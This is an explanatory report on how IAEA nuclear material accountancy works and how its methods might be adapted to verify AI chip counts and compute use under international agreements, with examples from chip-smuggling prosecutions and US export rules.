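# IAEA material accountancy as a model for accounting for AI compute

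## Nuclear safeguards, AI compute and the case for comparing them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, supports the civilian use of nuclear technology, develops standards for nuclear safety and security, and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear programs into weapons programs. These checks are called safeguards, and they center on material accountancy. A state keeps records of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the agency, whose inspectors then count, weigh and measure what is on site. Since about 2023, AI governance researchers have asked whether states could account in the same way for the specialized chips that AI systems need.

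How much the IAEA may check in a state depends on their safeguards agreement. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists three types. The nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 have voluntary-offer agreements, a few states outside the treaty have agreements limited to specific items, and the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states have comprehensive safeguards agreements. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, so that the agency can detect in time if the state diverts a significant quantity of it to nuclear explosives. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the state must declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on its territory and let inspectors measure the material,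 check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state's declaration is incorrect if the listed material is missing or not in the stated amount, and incomplete if the state left material or facilities off the list. Inspectors can test correctness by checking the material at the listed locations, but recounting the drums in a declared store will not reveal a drum in an undeclared warehouse.

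Under comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state also declares certain non-nuclear sites and the agency can more easily inspect a suspect location. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find what a state has hidden.

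The agency answers the two questions separately in its yearly conclusions. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a news account of the results for 2025, reports that 182 states had comprehensive agreements. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 95, it could conclude this only for *declared* material, either because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed (63 states) or because the state had no Additional Protocol in force (32). So even the mature nuclear system gives full assurance for fewer than half of these states. Gaps can also last a long time. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency was still asking for a credible explanation of undeclared material and activities at three Iranian locations, which it tied to a program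 that ran until the early 2000s.

Nuclear accounting works partly because inspectors count uranium and plutonium. Baker gives two reasons for this focus. Getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, harder than design or assembly, and both elements are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. An AI counterpart would have to be an input that developers of the most capable systems need and that outsiders can find and measure.

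### Chips, clusters and operations

Compute is the usual candidate for AI's counterpart to nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) defines it as the aggregate processing power that developers use to train AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the standard reference chip, though it is no longer the newest. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job, and a data center is the site that supplies one or more clusters with power and cooling.

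Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and often months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chip can usually do either, so counting the chips is not enough to determine which they are being used for.

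The unit for the amount of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. No chip reaches its theoretical top speed for long, since it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of the top speed that a job achieves. With one chip in use for one hour as an accelerator-hour, the relation is:

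FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × top speed per second × utilization

Knowing exactly how many chips ran, and for how long, gives only an estimate of the FLOP they performed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a top speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, so one accelerator-hour at 50 percent utilization yields about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate, a training run of GPT-4's size would need roughly 5.6 million accelerator-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 H100s and nearly eight months on 1,000. At 25 percent utilization, the same chips would perform half as many operations in the same time. The top speed also varies with the number format, because a chip works faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

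Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents to add them up. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two.

Of these units, chips and H100-equivalents measure a stock, as kilograms of plutonium do, while accelerator-hours and FLOP measure the use of that stock over a period. The difference matters for any comparison with nuclear material because a state that removes plutonium from a store leaves less of it there, whereas a company can use its chips for a month on a forbidden training run and still have every chip in its rack at the end.

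### Why compute rather than something else

Governments wrote rules based on AI compute before anyone had a way to audit it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to belong to a class with extra duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 imposed reporting duties above compute thresholds until it was revoked in January 2025. Such rules resemble a nuclear safeguards system with declarations but no inspectors. Ansari points out that they rely on figures companies report about themselves, and that the EU, the US and the UK, which takes a voluntary approach, all lack an independent technical means of verifying those figures.

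The case for building on compute anyway rests on its physical character. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not speak for the UN, lists five properties. Compute is necessary, since the amount used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large clusters need large sites. Governments can exclude others from it, they can quantify it, and its production is concentrated, with one company, TSMC in Taiwan, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Exclusion also matters for bookkeeping. A chip that leaves one site has to be somewhere else, so a ledger of locations can balance, which it could not do for datasets because copying one leaves the original in place.

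AI chips may be easier to oversee than nuclear goods because their production is more concentrated. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He also says the analogy would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

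Baker and colleagues compare compute with the other resources AI developers need on two properties that make verification less intrusive. An inspector can watch a specialized resource without watching a lot of unrelated activity, and a resource with a large physical footprint is harder to hide.

| Resource | Specialized for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (high-end AI chips) | Relatively specialized | Relatively large |
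| Data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively specialized | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water | No | Varies |

Only compute does well in both columns. Algorithms for the largest models are often proprietary and specific to that use, but they fit on a storage drive. Developers use similar datasets for small and large models. Staff do not spend all their time on AI, and many people outside the field could acquire the skills. Electricity comes closest to compute, because AI data centers draw an unusual amount of power for their size and often have their own substations. But power travels through a grid, so it can be hard to trace a power plant's output to all its uses. Water is a poor guide, since some data centers evaporate large amounts for cooling and others use chillers that need almost none.

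These ratings are the judgment of researchers in a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, and phrases like "relatively large" are not based on measurements. The ranking still looks sound for the case they have in mind, thousands of chips in use for several months. It is weaker for small numbers of chips, because the footprint comes from the cluster, including its cooling plant and power lines, and hardly at all from any single chip. A detector may pick up radiation from plutonium in a box, but a switched-off chip in a box emits nothing.

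### From analogy to proposals

Baker's 2023 paper was, as far as he could find, the first detailed study of verification in the nuclear analogy. He reviewed non-proliferation treaties, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and nuclear test bans, and asked whether rules on large-scale AI training would be harder to verify. He concluded that the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear verification had managed, but only with substantial preparation. This would include developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the user's data and code. States would also benefit from starting with a limited system that could expand, as IAEA inspections expanded from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities. Baker conceded that states would probably accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security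 was a lower priority for them.

Two years later, Baker and colleagues based their own framework on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations, but found they had to adapt that distinction because completeness has two parts for AI. A verifier has to know that nobody is hiding a data center, which is the familiar problem from nuclear safeguards, and that the known data centers did nothing beyond what their operators declared. The second task is compute accounting, which means checking that the uses a party declared match the compute it had available. How much compute accounting a treaty needs depends on the rule it enforces. A simple cap on how much computing power a party may own requires only declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters, while a ban on certain kinds of training requires evidence about use.

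The most far-reaching proposal to use such methods is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which was inspired by the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would cap training runs in FLOP and verify the cap by tracking chips from the factory onward and monitoring their use. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because AI chips are specialized and expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and frontier development takes thousands of them. They admit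 that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The accounting provisions are worth studying even for readers who reject the halt, since the parties to a milder treaty would also need to know where the chips are.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, setting aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She judges each counterpart by how technically difficult it is, how much multilateral cooperation it needs, which parties would be willing to act, and how soon it could happen. Her most promising example is a shared database of public information about AI development, like the one the agency's analysts use, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as middling.

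Krawec discusses three tools at length and gives the lowest rating to the one closest to accountancy, a confidential hardware inventory report. It is her counterpart to the nuclear system's physical inventory listing, which itemizes all the material at a facility by type, quantity, form and location. In the report, a developer or data center operator would list its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound but rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand such a report. A data center operator could easily produce the list, but tracking what the equipment does is technically harder. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chip, are also the least mature.

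Others think the nuclear comparison misleads from the start. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn titled their article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, and Ian Stewart (*Why the IAEA Model May Not Be Best for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*) and Akash Wasil (*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*) question whether the IAEA is a good template. According to Krawec, critics usually reject the IAEA model because of differences in the technology, in enforceability and in the role of states. Critics worry that better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so even a perfectly accurate ledger could fail to show a growing danger. On enforcement, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction. Private companies also own much of the hardware, and both they and their governments may treat the location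 and size of a cluster as a secret. Krawec replies that critics mostly object to the organization as a whole, which leaves open whether particular tools would work.

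## How the IAEA balances the books on nuclear material

The physical inventory listing, which Krawec would adapt into a hardware report for data centers, is one document in an accounting cycle that nuclear plants usually complete once a year. The rules come from the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. Under this model, material accountancy is "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance", complemented by seals and cameras. At the end of its checks, the agency must state how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area over a set period, with the margin of error.

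A fuel fabrication plant is a good example because it handles uranium first as loose material and then as separate objects. Enriched uranium, which contains more of the fissile isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does, arrives in cylinders as uranium hexafluoride. The plant converts it to uranium dioxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, seals the pellets inside metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies for a reactor.

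### Opening the books

Accounting begins with a state's initial report on all its nuclear material under safeguards. The report describes the material as it stood on the last day of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and the state must send it within 30 days of that date. The agency uses the report to set up a single inventory for the state, regardless of which country the material came from, and sends inspectors to check it. It then updates the inventory with the state's later reports and its own findings.

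The agency also uses the state's design information to divide the plant into material balance areas, each with its own account. Staff must be able to determine the inventory of each area and every transfer in or out. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) suggests a natural boundary for such plants, between processing loose material and handling finished fuel. In this example, the first area runs from the cylinder store to the point where workers load pellets into rods, and the second holds the rods and assemblies. Staff have to measure the uranium in the first area but can count objects in the second. The size of an area should depend on how accurately staff can balance its books, since the same percentage error could hide more uranium in a large area than in a small one.

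Within each area, the agency picks key measurement points, where the material is in a form that staff can measure. They measure flows at some points, such as the scale that weighs arriving cylinders or the station that measures waste before disposal, and stocks at others, such as the powder store.

### Records and reports during the year

The plant's operator keeps two kinds of records. Accounting records list every movement of material into or out of an area, the measurements behind each physical count, and any corrections, each of which must identify the entry it changes. Operating records show where the figures came from, including how staff calibrated instruments, took samples and investigated accidental losses. The operator must keep both for at least five years. The records make it possible to calculate the book inventory for any day by taking the last physical count, adding everything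 that has come in since, and subtracting everything that has gone out.

Each entry covers one batch, a portion of material described by a single set of measurements, such as one drum or several similar drums. For enriched uranium, the entry must give both the total uranium and the fissile part of it, so the plant has to do more than weigh the drum. Pure uranium dioxide is about 88 percent uranium by weight, so a drum with 100 kg of the powder holds about 88 kg of uranium. If that uranium is 4 percent enriched, about 3.5 kg of it is uranium-235. Some codes in the entry show whether the plant measured the batch itself or copied a figure from elsewhere. Others describe the material, such as BQ2F for complete, fresh assemblies of oxide fuel.

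Under the IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017), the data must be good enough for inspectors to audit where the material is, plan which items to sample and estimate the errors. The state turns the operator's records into three types of report: the inventory change report, the physical inventory listing and the material balance report. The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* provides templates for these, using a fictional country called Neptune.

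The state sends an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of any month in which material moved. For a delivery of cylinders, the report identifies the batch, the date, and the areas that shipped and received the uranium. Short notes explain the changes and announce plans such as the next physical count. Waste needs its own entries. Uranium that the plant has measured and thrown away leaves the inventory permanently, provided it is no longer suitable for nuclear use. If the plant stores waste from which it cannot currently recover the uranium, that uranium leaves the area's inventory but stays under safeguards.

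A transfer between two areas produces an entry at each end, and the agency tries to match them. It sends the state a list of unmatched shipments and receipts twice a year, and a separate list for imports every quarter. Both leave out amounts below about 0.2 percent of a significant quantity, the agency's measure of how much material could be enough for a bomb. The receiving plant also checks the amount. If the shipper declared 100 kg in a drum and the plant measures 95 kg, the books show a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg. Someone who wanted to hide a shipment would therefore have to falsify the records of two sites, often in two countries.

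Monthly reports are of limited use to an inspector who wants to know what is in the plant today, so some operators also send daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox. A fuel plant might report its receipts, material in process, finished product and shipments this way. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and compare the latest figures with what they find. The operator has to commit to the figures before knowing whether anyone will check them.

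### Striking the balance

Once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, which means that staff identify and measure everything in the area. Powder inside a furnace or a pipe is hard to weigh, so they normally run the process down first. They then compare the result with the book inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

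Suppose that the plant's processing area began the year with 500 kg of uranium, received 300 kg, and sent out 290 kg in rods and waste. By the books, it should now hold 510 kg, but staff find 508 kg:

MUF = (500 + 300 − 290) − 508 = 2 kg

The state reports the calculation in a material balance report, due within 30 days of the count. For this area, it would look like this:

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
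|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 500 |
| Increases | 300 |
| Decreases | 290 |
| Ending book inventory | 510 |
| Shipper/receiver differences | 0 |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 510 |
| Ending physical inventory | 508 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2 |

If the plant had measured the incoming 300 kg as 299 kg, the missing kilogram would appear on a separate line as a shipper/receiver difference. The adjusted book inventory would be 509 kg and MUF would be 1 kg. The separate line keeps a disagreement between two sites' measurements from looking like a loss inside one of them.

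The physical inventory listing, attached to the report, itemizes every batch that makes up the 508 kg. The next year's beginning inventory is also 508 kg, so the missing 2 kg is not carried forward. A plant that lost 2 kg every year would produce the same unremarkable balance each time. The agency can catch this by adding up material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods.

A MUF of 2 kg can arise without anyone taking uranium, because all measurements have errors and some material stays behind in equipment. MUF is negative when staff find more material than the books show. At uranium fuel plants, the agency expects measurement uncertainty of about 0.3 percent when an operator closes a balance, or roughly 1.5 kg on a book inventory of 510 kg. Statistical tests show whether a given MUF is too large for measurement error to explain. In the second area, which holds sealed rods and assemblies,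 MUF should be zero, and any other result means there is a problem to investigate, such as a mistake in the records.

A small MUF does not prove that everything is there, either. Suppose the operator secretly removes 5 kg of powder before the count. If the operator reports the stock honestly, the ending inventory is 503 kg and MUF rises to 7 kg, which the operator may hope to blame on poor measurements. If the inventory listing still shows 508 kg, MUF stays at 2 kg, and inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring the drums. The operator could also invent 5 kg of discarded waste. Recorded decreases would then be 295 kg and the book inventory 505 kg, so an honest count of 503 kg would again give a MUF of 2 kg. The IAEA glossary calls entries that an operator can use this way "MUF tuners". Inspectors therefore have to check receipts, shipments and waste as well as the final count.

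### How inspectors check the count

Inspectors come during the operator's count or soon after it. They first compare the ledger with shipping documents and weighing records, then with the reports the state has sent. From these records, they independently calculate how much uranium the area should contain. They then take the operator's itemized list into the stores, group similar items and examine a sample from each group.

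The IAEA's model agreement gives inspectors several ways to avoid relying on the operator's word. They can bring their own instruments, watch staff take samples and calibrate equipment, and obtain duplicate samples for the agency to analyze. They may also ask the operator to measure a standard provided by the agency. This last test checks how accurate the plant's measurements are in general. The less accurate they are, the more uranium an operator could remove without producing a suspicious amount of material unaccounted for (MUF).

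Inspectors have to consider three kinds of defect in each item: a gross defect, where all or most of the declared material is missing; a partial defect, where some fraction of it remains; and a bias defect, where only a small fraction is missing. The kind they are likely to find depends on how an operator would steal material.

An operator who wants to take 5 kg of uranium from a store of 100 drums, each holding 5 kg, could empty one drum and fill it with sand. A simple radiation detector would reveal this gross defect, but the inspectors would first have to pick the right drum out of 100. The operator could instead take half the uranium from each of two drums. That doubles the number of defective drums, but a detector that only shows whether uranium is present would no longer be enough. Or the operator could take 50 grams from every drum. Any drum the inspectors chose would then be defective,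 but it would be short by only 1 percent, so they would need a very accurate measurement to notice.

Inspectors test many items with quick methods and a few with precise ones. The quick methods include counting, weighing and measuring the gamma rays or neutrons that an item emits. Weighing alone would not reveal that an operator had replaced enriched uranium with the same weight of natural uranium. To look for bias defects, inspectors weigh the item, take a small representative sample and have a laboratory determine how much uranium it contains and how enriched it is. The agency has its own laboratories for this at Seibersdorf in Austria, and inspectors can do some of the work at the plant with portable equipment.

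Inspectors can sample fuel pellets at the loading station, before the pellets are sealed in a rod. After that, they cannot remove pellets for analysis without destroying the rod, but they can scan it from end to end with a gamma-ray detector to confirm that it is full.

### Seals and cameras between counts

Inspectors' knowledge of the inventory begins to go out of date when they leave, so the IAEA uses containment and surveillance to keep it valid for longer. Containment means physical features, such as walls or the body of a container, that prevent anyone from reaching or moving the material undetected. Surveillance means observation of the material by cameras and other recording devices or by inspectors on site. The aim of both is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nothing has changed since the last check.

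The IAEA uses seals to show whether someone has opened a container. A passive seal has no electronics. It can close a wire loop around a container's lid, and its number and unique markings make it hard to replace with a copy. An active seal has a battery and monitors its loop, often a fiber-optic cable, logging each time someone opens the loop. Inspectors examine the container and the loop as well as the seal, because a thief could leave the seal intact and cut through the back of the container.

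If the seals on a store of fuel assemblies are intact, inspectors have less need to measure the assemblies again. Without seals and cameras during the count, workers could show inspectors a drum in one room, then move it to another room and present it again in place of a missing one. When inspectors cannot measure a batch right away, they can seal it until they can.

These devices do not measure how much uranium a container holds, so the uranium must be measured first. A broken seal does not prove theft, because a worker may have broken it by accident or in an emergency, so inspectors verify the material again. Where verifying it again would be difficult, the agency normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, so that a single failure is less likely to leave a gap in the record. The state must report without delay any unexpected change in the containment that could have allowed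 someone to remove material.

Iran is a recent example of an interrupted record. In November 2025, the Director General of the IAEA (2025) told the agency's board that inspectors had returned to the country and visited many of the facilities that the June military attacks had not affected. But Iran had not yet restored full inspections, including at the damaged sites, and the agency urgently needed to establish the status of its low and high enriched uranium. Accurate records from before the attacks could help inspectors know what to look for, but could not show where the uranium was afterward.

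### From a plant's balance to a conclusion about a state

The agency reports back to the state twice. It first sends the inspection results, including any discrepancies, usually within 60 days of the inspection. These results are preliminary because samples may still be in the laboratory. Once it has verified the physical inventory and the balance is closed, the agency sends a second statement with its conclusions for the material balance area, including the material unaccounted for (MUF). It usually does so within 60 days of the end of the month of the verification.

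A discrepancy is any inconsistency within the operator's records, or between them and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. Many discrepancies have innocent explanations, but an unexplained one may lead the agency to determine that declared material is missing. If the closed balance shows a significant inventory difference, the agency treats it as a possible anomaly, an unusual condition that might result from diversion. The agency puts refusing access and tampering with its equipment in the same category, so a state cannot avoid suspicion by keeping inspectors away from a bad balance.

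A group of agency staff then evaluates the state as a whole, combining the accounting results with other information, such as satellite images, trade records and scientific publications. From this, the agency draws a conclusion for the year. Work like that at the fuel plant mainly supports the narrower conclusion, about *declared* material. The broader conclusion, about *all* material, also requires the agency to evaluate whether the state has anything undeclared.

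The narrower conclusion does not imply suspicion. Morocco first received the broader conclusion for 2024 (Energy Jobline, 2025), and nothing in the wording suggests that its declared material had been in doubt before.

Twelve states with comprehensive agreements received neither conclusion for 2025. These are probably states that still have the original version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends many safeguards procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. The agency's board decided in 2005 that this version was a weakness, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states that use it. Fifteen states still used it in 2024, and the European Union, in a statement to the board, praised those that amended their protocols in 2025. For the remaining states, the lack of a conclusion means that the agency has too little basis for one, not that it has found material missing.

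Inspectors can draw even the broader conclusion without accounting for every gram. A nonzero MUF is expected at plants that process loose uranium, and inspectors measure only a sample of the items. The agency designs its samples to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion of a given size at what it calls the high level of checking, and a 50 percent chance at the medium level. The conclusion is a judgment from this evidence about what happened to the material during the year, and it doesn't cover what the state might do with the material later.

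## What would count as diversion or misuse of compute

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. They can find diversion if uranium has left a fuel plant and the state cannot explain where it went.

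Misuse, under the same kind of agreement, is the undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared site. In the glossary's example, an operator puts unrecorded uranium targets into a reactor under safeguards, lets the reactor turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and takes the targets out. Under agreements limited to specific items, misuse means using a listed item for a forbidden purpose. The first definition depends on what the state declared and the second on its purpose. A compute treaty would have to choose between them or combine them.

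A state with a comprehensive agreement may take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor, without this counting as diversion. It has to inform the agency and agree with it on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply.

Diversion of AI chips would mean removing them from declared and permitted use, either for a forbidden use or for an unknown one. Selling a chip or sending it for repair would not count as diversion if the company recorded it. Misuse would mean using chips at a declared site for a job that the operator did not declare or that the rules forbid.

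A company barred from owning advanced chips can also rent them in another country and use them over the internet. This has no close nuclear equivalent, because nobody can use another country's plutonium remotely. If the job is harmless and the operator describes it correctly, the only violation is that the customer is barred. Since the chips stay at a declared site, it makes sense to treat such rentals as misuse too.

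| Act | Are the chips still on site? | Term | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator secretly moves chips to an undeclared site | No | Diversion | A count of the chips |
| A declared cluster trains a forbidden model | Yes | Misuse | A record of what the chips did |
| A barred company rents declared chips | Yes | Misuse | A record of who used them |

### Smuggled servers

Most of the public evidence of diversion comes from criminal cases over US export controls. The United States requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to China but, until November 2026, did not require one for Malaysia or Singapore. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through those two countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million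 in AI hardware to China* (2026), one order was for 27 servers with H100 chips and cost about $7.6 million. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, prosecutors allege, an accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. Lui's company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia.

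Servers of this type normally hold eight chips, so the order probably covered 216 H100s. At the same price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 of them. The true number may be quite different, because Lui is also accused of exporting the older A100.

In a second, larger case, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of US AI technology to China. The servers contained H100s and the newer H200s and B200s, so the total was probably tens of thousands of chips. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The third defendant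 was a fugitive when the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the charges. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

The indictment in that case also alleges that in December 2025 Sun helped set up dummy servers to deceive a Commerce Department officer who had come to check equipment in storage. The real servers were already in China. In the IAEA's terms, each dummy was a gross defect, like a drum full of sand, and an inspector who only counted boxes would have missed it.

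In both cases, the servers disappeared on the way to their declared customers, before any data center had recorded them. If both countries had kept accounts like those for nuclear material, the shipment of 27 servers would have had no matching receipt in Kuala Lumpur. A false receipt would have hidden the problem only until someone checked the stock.

Three people face US charges of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Court cases are a poor basis for estimating the total number of smuggled chips, because they cover only the schemes that investigators found and much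 of what they allege is unproven. But they do suggest that smugglers can move thousands of chips, the scale that matters for training large models.

### A full inventory and a broken rule

Smuggling is the kind of violation that accountancy handles best, because something is missing. Misuse is harder. Consider a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s whose operator says that it only runs finished models for customers. For one 30-day month, the operator secretly uses all of it to train a forbidden model. That gives 7.2 million accelerator-hours, or about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50 percent utilization, more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Inspectors arrive the next day and find 10,000 working chips with the right serial numbers. The chip account balances exactly:

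Unaccounted chips = (10,000 + 0 − 0) − 10,000 = 0

Nuclear inspectors face a version of this problem because, in the reactor example, they could count every declared fuel assembly and find nothing wrong. But plutonium is a physical substance, so the operator still has to remove the targets, separate the plutonium chemically and store it, and inspectors can look for signs of each step. A forbidden training run, by contrast, produces a file, which the operator can copy to a storage drive and carry away.

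Nuclear accountancy therefore tracks the main danger much more closely than a chip count does. A state that wants a bomb must at some point possess the material, so a shortage in the books is direct evidence of what the treaty forbids. A state that wants a forbidden model can build it without moving its chips, and has a reason to move them only if someone is checking how they are used. Inspectors therefore need to check use to catch cheating at the declared site, and to count chips so that a cheater can't escape those checks by moving the chips elsewhere.

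Accelerator-hours behave more like uranium than chips do, because an operator who spends an hour of a chip's time on one job cannot spend it again on another. That makes a second account possible:

Unaccounted hours = hours available − hours in declared jobs − idle hours

If the operator of the 10,000-chip cluster declared 5 million chip-hours of customer work and 400,000 idle chip-hours, 1.8 million of the cluster's 7.2 million chip-hours would be unexplained. At the same utilization, those hours could supply about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the compute used to train GPT-4. An operator could hide them by overstating idle time or customer work, much as a fuel plant could report waste it never produced. The balance is therefore useful only if someone other than the operator can measure what the chips did.

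### Four things to verify

Compute can be misused even when every chip in the inventory is accounted for. To address this, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, two for the uses a party has declared and two for undeclared uses.

- **1A:** Verify that the party's AI models and their outputs came from the process that it declared.
- **1B:** Verify that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, for instance that a model passed a certain safety test.
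- **2A:** Verify that the party has accounted for all use of its known AI data centers.
- **2B:** Verify that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations.

The unexplained 1.8 million hours would be a failure under 2A. If the operator instead declared all 7.2 million hours but described the training as customer work, the hours would balance and only 1A could reveal the false description. Smuggled chips come under 2B. Two of the four subgoals depend on counting chips, though counting is not itself a subgoal. A verifier needs the number of chips to calculate the available hours, and a chip missing from one site may be part of a hidden cluster at another.

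The IAEA has three general objectives under comprehensive agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Subgoals 2A and 2B resemble the second and third of these. Subgoal 1B has no close nuclear counterpart, because two training runs of the same size can produce a harmless model and a dangerous one, while a kilogram of plutonium of a given composition is equally dangerous whoever made it.

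The framework deliberately leaves out small-scale activities, and it is still mostly a plan. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could get around the technical checks, whether built into chips or attached to them. Whistleblower programs, national intelligence and staff interviews could start sooner and apply to all four subgoals, but it is unclear how well they would work. Even perfect verification would show only that a party had followed a technical rule, such as a cap on training FLOP, not that the rule made anyone safer.

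### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026, the United States applied its export controls to one form of misuse, companies renting chips they are barred from buying. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, issued an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, before public comment. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

American controls already limited who could receive the chips. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a license wherever they were (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). For chips sold to China under license, a January rule made the importer responsible for keeping barred users from accessing them remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined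 for China*, 2026). The rules on renting chips in a third country were less settled. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that gives certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the threshold to about 750 H100s. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

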